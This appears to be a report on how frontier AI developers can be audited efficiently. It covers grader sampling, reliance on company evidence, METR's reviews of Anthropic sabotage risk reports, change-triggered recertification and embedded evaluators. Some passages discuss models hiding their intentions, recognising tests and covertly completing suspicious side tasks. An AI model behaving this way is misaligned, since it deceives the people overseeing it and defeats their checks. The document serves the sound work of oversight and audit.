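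Auditors can measure a grader's catch rate directly by planting test cases. If they add 100 transcripts with known problems to those being graded and the grader flags 90, its true catch rate for problems like those is probably between about 82% and 95%. Auditors can also plant the problem in a model, as AuditBench does, which tests the scenarios as well as the grader.

An ordinary model may already show a behaviour that testers plant in an altered one. When Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten planted behaviours, it clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one on nine. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. An auditor who looked only at the totals would have wrongly concluded that Bloom had failed, when it had measured both models correctly.

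People can also read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader didn't flag. Reading 300 takes 50 hours and has only about a 15% chance of turning up any of the five misses. Even if all 300 were harmless, about 95 bad transcripts could remain unread. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten remained, people would have to read about 2,450, which would use up a large part of the time saved. A small random sample is better at catching a grader that fails badly. If the grader had overlooked 200 transcripts containing a kind of misbehaviour that no one had thought to plant, reading 300 would almost certainly reveal it.

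Planting cases and reading a random sample work best together, because planted cases show how well the grader finds known problems and the sample can expose common problems that nobody expected. Neither is likely to catch a problem that is both rare and unexpected.

### Whether the savings last when more is at stake

Auditors will want to test more thoroughly when a mistake would do more damage. Suppose they run every scenario in the screening example five times and use two independent graders. They now have 50,000 transcripts, and people have to read about 5,100 of them, which takes 850 hours. That is still about 90% less than reading all 50,000, but it is more than nine times the 90 hours that automation seemed to require at first.

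Computing costs rise as well. Running and grading everything takes five times as many conversations and ten times as many gradings. Meridian Labs also recommends letting the judge reason at length, which adds to the cost, and longer conversations make every step more expensive. These costs can be large, as in the Hugging Face investigation, which used $400,000 of computing.

The saving per transcript therefore lasts, but the total cost of an audit may not fall. If nobody would otherwise have examined a low-risk surface, running Petri for a few hours and spending a day reading is clearly worthwhile, as long as auditors describe it as a light check in the report. In audits of weapons or sabotage risks, auditors will probably spend what they save on more runs, better graders and more human reading, and they should budget for this before promising to cover more surfaces.

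## Relying on work done by the company or by other auditors

Auditors can also save time through *reliance*, which means using another party's work as audit evidence instead of doing the work again. An auditor can rely on the company's own tests, which are detailed and current but come from the party under audit. Another auditor's findings are more independent, though that auditor may have studied a slightly different question. A regulator can also accept a whole audit that a company commissioned to satisfy a different regulator.

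### From reading a report to testing afresh

Suppose a developer tests its coding agent's hacking ability and gives the auditor the results. The auditor has several options, listed below roughly in order of cost.

| What the auditor does | Can reveal | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the company's report | Weak arguments; claims that go beyond the evidence | Results the company misreported or left out |
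| Questions staff and reads internal records | Omissions and inaccurate summaries | Anything staff don't know or didn't record |
| Reanalyses the raw results | Mistakes in scoring and arithmetic | Flaws in the test itself |
| Repeats a sample of the tests | Results that don't hold up; tests on the wrong version of the model | Errors outside the sample; flaws in the test itself |
| Designs and runs new tests | Flaws in the company's methods | Whatever the auditor's own methods overlook |

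Reanalysing raw results can be very good value, as Liu's corrections to HAL's records showed.

*Re-performance* means repeating a test the company has run, to see whether the result holds. It is a good way to confirm that the company ran the test it described on the model it described. But repeating a test exactly also repeats any flaw in it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria.

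The auditor also has to decide in advance how close a repeated result must be to the original, because a model's answers vary. If an agent solves 30% of tasks on average, two honestly conducted runs of a 100-task test could differ by as much as 13 percentage points by chance alone.

### Repeating 8 results out of 40

Suppose the developer's report contains 40 results, 4 of them wrong, and the auditor repeats 8 at random. The auditor misses every error if all four wrong results are among the 32 left alone. The chance of that is

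32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 ≈ 39%,

so the auditor catches at least one error 61% of the time. Raising this to 95% would mean repeating 21 of the 40. If only one result were wrong, repeating eight would catch it just 20% of the time.

These figures assume that repeating a test that gave a wrong result exposes the error. If two of the four errors come from badly designed tests, which give the same wrong result when repeated, the chance of catching at least one error falls to 36%.

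The auditor can do better by concentrating on the results that matter most. Suppose the company's safety case depends mainly on 10 of the 40 results, and the auditor repeats five of those and three of the other 30. If all four errors are among the critical ten, the auditor has a 98% chance of catching at least one. If all four are among the other 30, the chance is only 36%, but those errors probably do less damage.

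An auditor who finds one wrong result should repeat more results or stop relying on the report, rather than just ask the company to correct the error. There are probably more errors, because in this example repeating eight randomly chosen results reveals an average of 0.8 of the four errors.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in unusual detail how an outsider can use a company's own evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR. METR reviewed two more of the company's arguments in the first half of 2026.

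| Subject | Length of review | Evidence from Anthropic | Main objection | Effect of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Ten weeks in 2025 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, written answers, interviews | The model might hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing | METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Three weeks in 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | The model may recognise tests; little evidence sets an upper limit on its abilities | METR dropped two significant and six minor issues |
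| Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Seven weeks in 2026 | Confidential supplement, including the questions in a staff survey | The survey was too weak to support the conclusion | METR dropped one significant and one minor issue, expecting Anthropic to correct its text |

Asking follow-up questions exposed errors that repeating tests would not have found. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

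Anthropic's answers included estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model, which METR couldn't directly verify. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to see whether they would give the same account, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how one faulty result can weaken trust in a company's other results. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

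The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concentrated on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest probability available was "below 50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

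METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, sometimes while doubting the arguments for it. It criticised those arguments in detail, and in 2026 it explained which outside evidence had persuaded it, which suggests it was not simply deferring to the company. An auditor with no tests of its own would have had to trust a weak survey or reach no conclusion.

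Another weakness of both 2026 reviews was that Anthropic could veto their publication. It didn't use the veto, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor issue, but readers might not learn of a review that a company had blocked. METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future. Someone also has to request a review. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so when the report came out.

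### When financial auditors can use internal auditors' work

Many large companies employ internal auditors, who check the work of other departments. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), an international auditing standard, lets outside auditors use their work only under three conditions:

- the internal auditors' position in the company, and its policies, adequately support their objectivity;
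- they are competent enough;
- they work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control.

Even then, the outside auditor has to make all the significant judgements. The auditor must also do more of the work directly where the work requires more judgement or the risk of a material error is higher, and must always repeat some of the internal auditors' work. The outside auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, even when it relies on the internal auditors' work.

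The standard treats similar checks by staff who don't meet these conditions as part of the company's controls, so the outside auditor has to test how well the checks work. If a team tests its own coding agent before launch, those tests are one of the company's controls. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which wrote the internal reviews that METR read, is closer to an internal audit team because it examines an argument its colleagues made. Its members are clearly knowledgeable, but an outside auditor would still need to find out who can overrule them and whether criticising a launch could harm their careers.

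The rule about judgement would limit how much AI auditors save by relying on others' work. Counting how many hacking tasks a model solves takes little judgement, so an auditor could use the company's count and repeat a sample. But the auditor should do most of the work of deciding whether a model is hiding its goals, which takes much more judgement and is also slower and more expensive.

### Lighter and fuller compliance reviews

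*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests three designs for compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety policy. The paper distinguishes these from *adequacy* reviews, which assess whether the policy and how the company carries it out are good enough.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
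|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents and staff interviews | Also everyday communications, system logs and technical tests |
| Method | Grade the policy's promises as written | Turn the promises into a short list of checks | Turn them into a detailed list of checks |
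| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |

The minimalist design relies almost entirely on documents the company has written about itself. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such documents give limited assurance, because they show how a company intends to work rather than what its staff do. People outside the company might not learn whether the company passed. This could be useful practice for a company that has never been reviewed, but it would be a poor basis for public trust.

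The fuller designs depend on turning vague promises into specific actions that a reviewer can check. For example, a company that promises to keep its safety case accurate after launch might have to name two people to monitor it and review its threat models every quarter. The reviewer then checks a random sample of these actions. This is fairly cheap, and two reviewers should usually agree about whether a quarterly review meeting took place.

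A lighter design may save less money than it seems to, since some costs stay the same whatever the scope. Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may withhold information if they fear retaliation, and that reviewers may be lenient to keep a client. Private interviews and a reviewer with no other paid work for the company would help. But the checks concern compliance, so a company could pass them all even if its safety case was wrong.

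### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a company's own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some aircraft makers' employees, known as authorised representatives, do certification work on its behalf, though the manufacturer still pays them. For the 737 MAX, the FAA left much of this work to Boeing, including the safety assessment of new flight software called MCAS.

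MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle of the nose to the oncoming air. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, both after faulty sensor readings triggered the software. The crashes killed the 346 people on board.

A congressional investigation found that an authorised representative raised concerns within Boeing in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but nobody passed them on to the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reported. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the scrutiny it received, according to findings quoted by Good Morning America. FAA technical experts objected to some of Boeing's other decisions, but FAA managers overruled them at Boeing's request, according to Axios'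 *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, replied that two deadly crashes of a compliant plane showed that the rules were flawed. That seems right, but it doesn't show that delegation always fails. The FAA has delegated work for decades, and flying has become much safer in that time. The agency also doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every plane itself.

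Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under the act, the FAA approves the employees who do delegated work, and those employees can speak to the agency directly. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems and can face penalties for pressuring those employees. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors.

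AI auditors who rely on a company's tests could adopt similar protections. The staff who run the tests should be able to contact the auditor without going through a manager. The auditor should also check how the company decided which systems and changes were important, because a risky change that the company labels as minor may go untested. The same risk arises when developers decide for themselves that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" under the EU code.

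### Using another auditor's findings

An auditor who wants to use someone else's findings needs to know exactly how the work was done. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* because developers' reports frequently left out information that third parties would need to judge how rigorous their tests were. It proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use the standard as a checklist when they write reports, and outsiders can use it to judge existing ones.

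*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies these criteria to three reports from frontier developers that predate the standard. It adds that some developers already give more detail to selected organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. An auditor outside that group may therefore know that a test took place but not have enough information to rely on it.

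Good reporting makes a test easier to assess, but a developer could describe a weak test perfectly. An auditor who relies on another auditor's work also has to check that the earlier auditor examined the same version of the model, had enough access and wasn't under pressure from the company.

Auditors can save more work by sharing the tests themselves. If five auditors use the same hacking tasks, somebody has to build and check the tasks only once, and the results are easier to compare. But all five will miss whatever the tasks leave out, and developers will have more opportunities to adjust their models to the tasks. METR advised Anthropic to set aside some alignment tests and never use them to improve its models or methods. Auditors who share tests could similarly keep some private and replace them regularly.

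Auditors can also easily count the same evidence twice. For example, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that METR's testing was consistent with its own conclusion about automated AI research. This is useful support if METR gathered its evidence separately. But to the extent that METR's testing relied on information from Anthropic, a later auditor shouldn't treat METR's and Anthropic's findings as fully independent.

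### One audit accepted by many

Other industries let many regulators or customers use the same audit, with different limits on what it can replace.

| Scheme | What auditors examine | Who uses the result | What it doesn't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | A manufacturer's quality system | Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US | Each regulator's decision about a product; inspections after a suspected problem |
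| IOSA, run by the airlines' trade association | An airline's safety management and operations | Other airlines, especially those that sell seats on its flights | Supervision by national aviation authorities |
| Common Criteria | The security of a computing product | Government buyers in about 30 countries | Checks above the levels that countries have agreed to recognise |
| FedRAMP | The security of a cloud service | US federal agencies | Each agency's decision to accept the remaining risk |

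Shared audits can replace many separate ones. A device maker that sells in all five countries can replace up to five routine audits with one. If ten airlines each audited the other nine, they would carry out 90 audits, but if they shared one audit of each airline, they would need only ten. These reductions are upper limits, because some regulators and airlines would not otherwise have done their own audits.

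A shared audit can still be slow and costly for the audited company. Cloud providers have long complained about the time and money a FedRAMP approval takes. Sharing the audit saves work for dozens of agencies, but a slow approval can delay a product for all of them. In 2025 the programme began an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x to speed up approvals by automating more of the checks.

Counting avoided audits also doesn't show whether the shared audit finds as many problems as the separate audits it replaces. The airlines' association reports lower accident rates for airlines in IOSA, but safer airlines may be more likely to join.

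Common Criteria is probably the most useful model for AI audits. Member countries used to recognise one another's certificates up to level four of its seven assurance levels. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to level two, unless they have agreed on common requirements for the type of product. AI regulators could similarly accept a foreign auditor's results on simple, repeatable tests and do their own work on risks that need high assurance.

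### One audit for Illinois, California, New York and the EU

A single audit could probably provide most of the evidence that a developer needs for the rules in Illinois, California, New York and the EU, because the same models, security measures and records are relevant to all of them. The EU code also covers a broader range of risks than the California and New York laws, so an auditor who covered the EU's scope would gather much of what those two states need. Someone would still have to compare the EU code with the Illinois rules.

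One conclusion wouldn't be enough, because a company can comply with one set of rules and break another. The auditor could instead collect the evidence once and write a separate conclusion for each. Suppose a full audit costs $1 million and 70% of the work is common to all four sets of rules. Four separate audits would cost $4 million, while a combined audit would cost

$0.7 million + 4 × $0.3 million = $1.9 million.

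The regulators would first have to agree on who is qualified to do the audit, what access the auditor needs and how recent the evidence must be. They would also need the right to see the underlying files. Otherwise, a regulator with doubts could only accept the report as written or order a new audit, and a new audit would use up much of the saving.

### When every later auditor inherits an error

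Suppose the first auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, and four later auditors rely entirely on the first one's report. Readers see five favourable reports, but the chance that all five auditors miss the problem is still 20%. If the auditors had worked independently, each with a 20% chance of missing it, the chance that all five would miss it would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

If one system in five has such a problem, the first favourable report lowers the chance from 20% to about 5%. The four copies don't lower it any further. A reader who mistook the copies for independent audits would put the chance at about 0.008%, which is too low by a factor of about 600.

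Something like this has already happened with Irregular's misconfigured test environments. Each developer that used them could reasonably have assumed that a specialist firm with other large clients had configured them correctly.

Later auditors can reduce the danger by each redoing a small part of the original work. Suppose each of the four re-examines a random fifth of it, and would find the problem if it were in that fifth. The chance that at least one of them finds a problem the first auditor missed is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the chance that all five miss it falls from 20% to about 8%. If they agree to examine different fifths, it falls to 4%. Either way, the four re-examinations together take less work than one full audit. The real gain would be smaller, because a problem the first auditor missed is probably hard to find.

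The later auditors should use different methods where they can, and each report should state which findings the auditors checked themselves and which they took from someone else. Auditors also need a record of who has relied on whose work, so that if one of them discovers that the first auditor tested the wrong version of a model, the others can be told quickly and withdraw any conclusions that depended on that test.

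## Keeping audit findings current as systems change

An audit finding describes one version of a model, with particular settings, used in a particular way. If the company changes any of these, the finding may no longer apply, however good the audit was.

Even a careful review can be months behind. On 5 November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, though METR thought those models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then the finding was 16 weeks old and Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR included the July date in its conclusion, which makes the finding hard to misread. METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 in September, but it had only ten business days of API access and used five tasks. It mainly tested the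 model's effect on AI research and did not assess its alignment. So in November, customers had a deep review of the older models but only a fairly shallow one of Opus 5.5.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

Suppose a company makes material changes at random times, once every six weeks on average. The chance that it makes none in *t* weeks is exp(−*t*/6), which for an eight-week audit gives

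exp(−8/6) ≈ 26%.

The system therefore has a 26% chance of still being unchanged on the day the auditors finish. Six weeks later, the chance is 10%. For the hypothetical developer, which makes four material changes a year, the chance is 54% on the day the auditors finish.

The problem is a little less severe than this, because auditors gather evidence throughout the audit. A test run in the final week has an 85% chance of still being current when the audit ends, so auditors can run the tests most sensitive to change last. Companies also plan their releases, so auditors who know the schedule can start just after a release.

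### Matching the frequency to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes.

| What changes | Examples | When auditors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Governance, safety culture, security, plans for handling incidents | A deep review every year or half-year |
| In distinct steps | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | A review after each event |
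| Constantly | Model behaviour, settings, how people use the system | Automated monitoring that logs changes and sends alerts |

If a company reorganises its safety decision-making once every three years on average, a finding about it has a 72% chance of still holding after a year. A finding about a system that changes every six weeks has about a 1% chance of lasting half a year. Yearly reviews are therefore reasonable for governance but nearly useless for a chatbot's settings. Brundage and colleagues add that review frequency should also depend on how much a change could affect the risk.

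Event-based reviews can still overwhelm auditors. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If each had triggered a three-week review, the total would have been 240 auditor-weeks. Auditors need a severity threshold for starting a review, and they can review incidents with the same cause together.

Automated monitoring has a similar problem with false alarms. A program might test each of the invented developer's 24 surfaces every night and compare the results with the audit's. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about 438 a year. Cutting the chance to 0.1% reduces this to about nine, but the program will then miss smaller changes.

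### Certificates that lapse

Most certificates have an expiry date, but a date alone works badly for AI because the system can change before then. If a system averages four material changes a year, at random times, there is a 2% chance that it will still be unchanged when a one-year certificate expires. To keep that chance above 80%, the certificate would have to expire in less than three weeks.

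Brundage and colleagues suggest *live certification*, in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate when one of those conditions no longer holds. A certificate for a coding agent might cover one model version, with its filter at the March setting and no web access. If the company adds web access in April, the certificate lapses until the auditor has reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already have versions of this. An aviation company whose activities no longer meet the terms of its approval must apply to amend it.

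A certificate can only be kept current if somebody notices that the system has changed. Brundage and colleagues expect only limited continuous monitoring at AAL-2 and reserve certificates that degrade automatically for AAL-3, which they thought very difficult when they wrote. For now, a live certificate mostly depends on the company telling the auditor what it is about to change, so it should also have an expiry date to limit the damage from unreported changes.

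Lapsing certificates also give companies an incentive to call changes minor. Worse, a company might delay an urgent filter repair because it would suspend the certificate. Auditors could prevent such delays by letting the company make safety repairs immediately and marking the certificate "under review" for a fixed period.

### What re-examining only the changes would save

The invented developer needs 288 auditor-weeks a year if auditors spend three weeks on each of 24 surfaces after each of four changes. Suppose they instead examine everything after the first change, and after each of the other three changes they re-examine only the six surfaces it affected. They already have the tests and know the system, so each re-examination takes 1.5 weeks. The yearly work might then be:

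- full examination: 24 × 3 = 72 weeks;
- re-examinations: 3 × 6 × 1.5 = 27 weeks;
- deciding which surfaces each change affects: 3 × 2 = 6 weeks;
- running the automated monitoring: 20 weeks.

The total is 125 weeks, less than half the original 288. If building the monitoring takes 60 weeks, the first-year total rises to 185 weeks, still 103 fewer than the original.

The saving disappears if every change replaces the underlying model and all 24 surfaces need three full weeks again. That would take 314 weeks of work a year, even without the setup. Re-examining only what changed therefore works best for the many adjustments between major models.

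The auditors can also be wrong about which surfaces a change affects. If a change breaks one of the 18 they skip, it may go unchecked until the next full examination. A short automated test of all 24 surfaces after each change would catch obvious failures with little effort, though it would probably miss subtle ones.

### When a change is material

There is no agreed test for a material change, but four rules seem plausible. Auditors could count a change as material if:

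- the company gives the model a new version number;
- the model gains more than five percentage points on an agreed benchmark;
- the change is on a fixed list, such as new tool access, a changed filter or a new internal use;
- it makes an assumption in the safety case false.

A good rule has to catch small changes with large effects and ignore harmless ones.

| Change | New version | Benchmark gain | Fixed list | Safety case |
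|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can now browse the web | Misses | Probably misses | Catches | Catches if the case assumes no web access |
| The filter blocks 80% of attacks, down from 90% | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| The limit on tokens per task rises from 2.5 million to 50 million | Misses | Catches only if someone retests at the new limit | Catches only if listed | Catches if the case states the limit |
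| Engineers let the chatbot's model edit the company's own code | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches if the case states the permitted uses |
| A test environment is online by mistake | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches only if someone checks the connection |
| A new version has a reworded greeting | False alarm | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

These changes can have large effects. In the earlier safety case, where monitoring catches 80% of the attempts that get past the filter, the weaker filter raises the share of successful attacks from 2% to 4%. Raising the token limit might only require editing one number, but the same increase made models look far more capable in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

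The version rule is the worst, since it misses all five dangerous changes and is triggered by the harmless one. The benchmark rule has problems beyond those in the table. If an unchanged model solves 30% of tasks on average, its score on a second run of 100 tasks will be more than five points higher about one time in five, just by chance. A company could also release five versions that each gain three points without ever triggering the rule, even though the model had improved by 15 points. Auditors should therefore compare each version with the one they audited, not with the previous version. The same drift could also weaken the EU code's exemption for "similarly safe" models if the reference model kept changing.

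The safety-case rule follows the risk most closely, but only if the company has written down the right assumptions. Combining it with a fixed list seems best, because the list covers common changes the company might not have thought to mention.

Someone also has to apply the rules honestly. The company could log every change, including those it considers minor, and let the auditor check a random sample. If 5 of 200 supposedly minor changes are material, checking 20 gives a 41% chance of finding at least one. That chance is low for a single year, but repeating the check each year would make habitual mislabelling risky.

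### Checking that customers get the audited model

A current certificate is of little use to customers if the company gives them a different model from the one audited. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to check for this from AAL-2 upwards.

The most exact method uses a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in a model's weights will almost certainly change the hash. The auditor compares the hash of the audited weights with the hash of the weights on the servers that answer customers, which requires access to those servers. A mismatch doesn't always matter, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and this changes the hash even if the answers stay almost the same. The hash also doesn't cover filters, standing instructions or tools, so the auditor needs to compare those settings separately.

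Auditors without access to the servers can send the same prompts to the public service and to the audited copy, then compare the answers. The sequential tests described earlier detected a different model after a few dozen queries, but they nearly always missed a change in how random the answers were. If a company sends only 5% of requests to another model, an auditor needs 59 queries for a 95% chance that at least one reaches that model, and many more to recognise the difference.

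A third method is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it loaded. Brundage and colleagues list it at AAL-4, the most demanding level.

A dishonest company could recognise the auditor's account and give it the audited model while giving everyone else a different one. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and realistic prompts. This doesn't work for models that only the company's own staff use, because those have no public service to test.

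### Inspectors inside banks and nuclear plants

Embedded evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties because they can learn about a change at the same time as the company's staff. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which nobody can assess by testing the finished model alone.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic compares this to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because the banks know their own risks better than outsiders do. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic admits that the parallel isn't perfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, while METR depends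 on a contract with the company it examines.

Another difference is team size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people working 48 weeks a year provide 288 auditor-weeks, which is what the invented developer needs for a full examination after every change. If reading takes half of that time, only 144 remain, enough for the smaller programme, which needs 125, but not for the full one. A real frontier developer is probably much more complicated.

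The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

Both precedents show that being on site does not guarantee that inspectors will catch serious problems. Dozens of federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid to a thin inner lining, although resident inspectors had been at the plant for years.

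### From the September pledges to the first contracts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, the same day Altman made his pledge for OpenAI. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

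*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's seven principles for assessors' work gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use, but the published report may then describe a system the company has already changed. The report should therefore state what the company fixed and whether the assessor tested the repair.

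Publication was the hardest part of the negotiations. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open and announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic staff can share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague, Clubic reports. They still cannot share the model's architecture, because evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of access, in which evaluators would see less than METR but could publish without approval. Their publications would be subject to redactions, which the evaluators could challenge in public.

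The first results from METR's deeper access came three weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In October METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The terms for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas it announced only narrow categories of redaction for METR's embedded team. METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

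OpenAI signed its four agreements in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the admission is OpenAI's own. METR had asked for roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz notes that METR can set its own priorities within the one training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

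Apollo Research accepted an unusual condition on its interviews with OpenAI employees. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake, but hearing things that nobody wrote down is one of the main benefits of working inside a company, and the rule weakens it.

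### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, and a spokesperson said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, Boise State Public Radio reports.

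OpenAI disputes their account and says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors. Without the underlying records, outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. His claim is weak evidence because he is a party to the dispute, but evaluators could test it by recording how many employees decline interviews or ask for a manager to be present.

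A legal requirement might give evaluators more secure access. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether companies developing the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators.

### Better access against familiarity

Embedded evaluators don't have to renegotiate access or relearn the company's systems for every audit. They also have time to correct early misunderstandings, as METR's investigators did on their third visit to OpenAI. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to like them, adopt their assumptions or hesitate to embarrass them. Commercial ties can add to this bias. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

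The formula for audit quality shows how much familiarity would have to matter. Suppose visiting auditors have a 60% chance of finding a serious problem and a 95% chance of reporting it, which gives a quality of 0.57. Embedded evaluators have an 80% chance of finding the same problem. They do better as long as their chance of reporting it stays above

0.57 / 0.8 ≈ 71%.

With these numbers, embedded evaluators could be noticeably more lenient and still be the better choice. Their advantage shrinks if familiarity also makes them stop looking for problems, because they are then less likely to find them.

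The first teams have been in place for only weeks, so there is no track record yet of how strong the effect is in AI. Rotation is the usual remedy, but replacing a whole team at once would lose the knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile. A team of six could instead replace one person every few months. A visiting team that has never worked at the company could also re-examine a few of the embedded team's conclusions each year, using the same records. If the visitors regularly reach harsher conclusions, the embedded team has probably grown too close to the company.

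## Adding auditors without lowering the standard

Embedded teams, rotation and visiting reviewers all need qualified auditors, and new laws will soon increase demand for these auditors. Training and hiring more of them is the most obvious way to cover more risks, but it works only if the new auditors can find serious problems and have good reason to report them.

### What the new laws require of auditors

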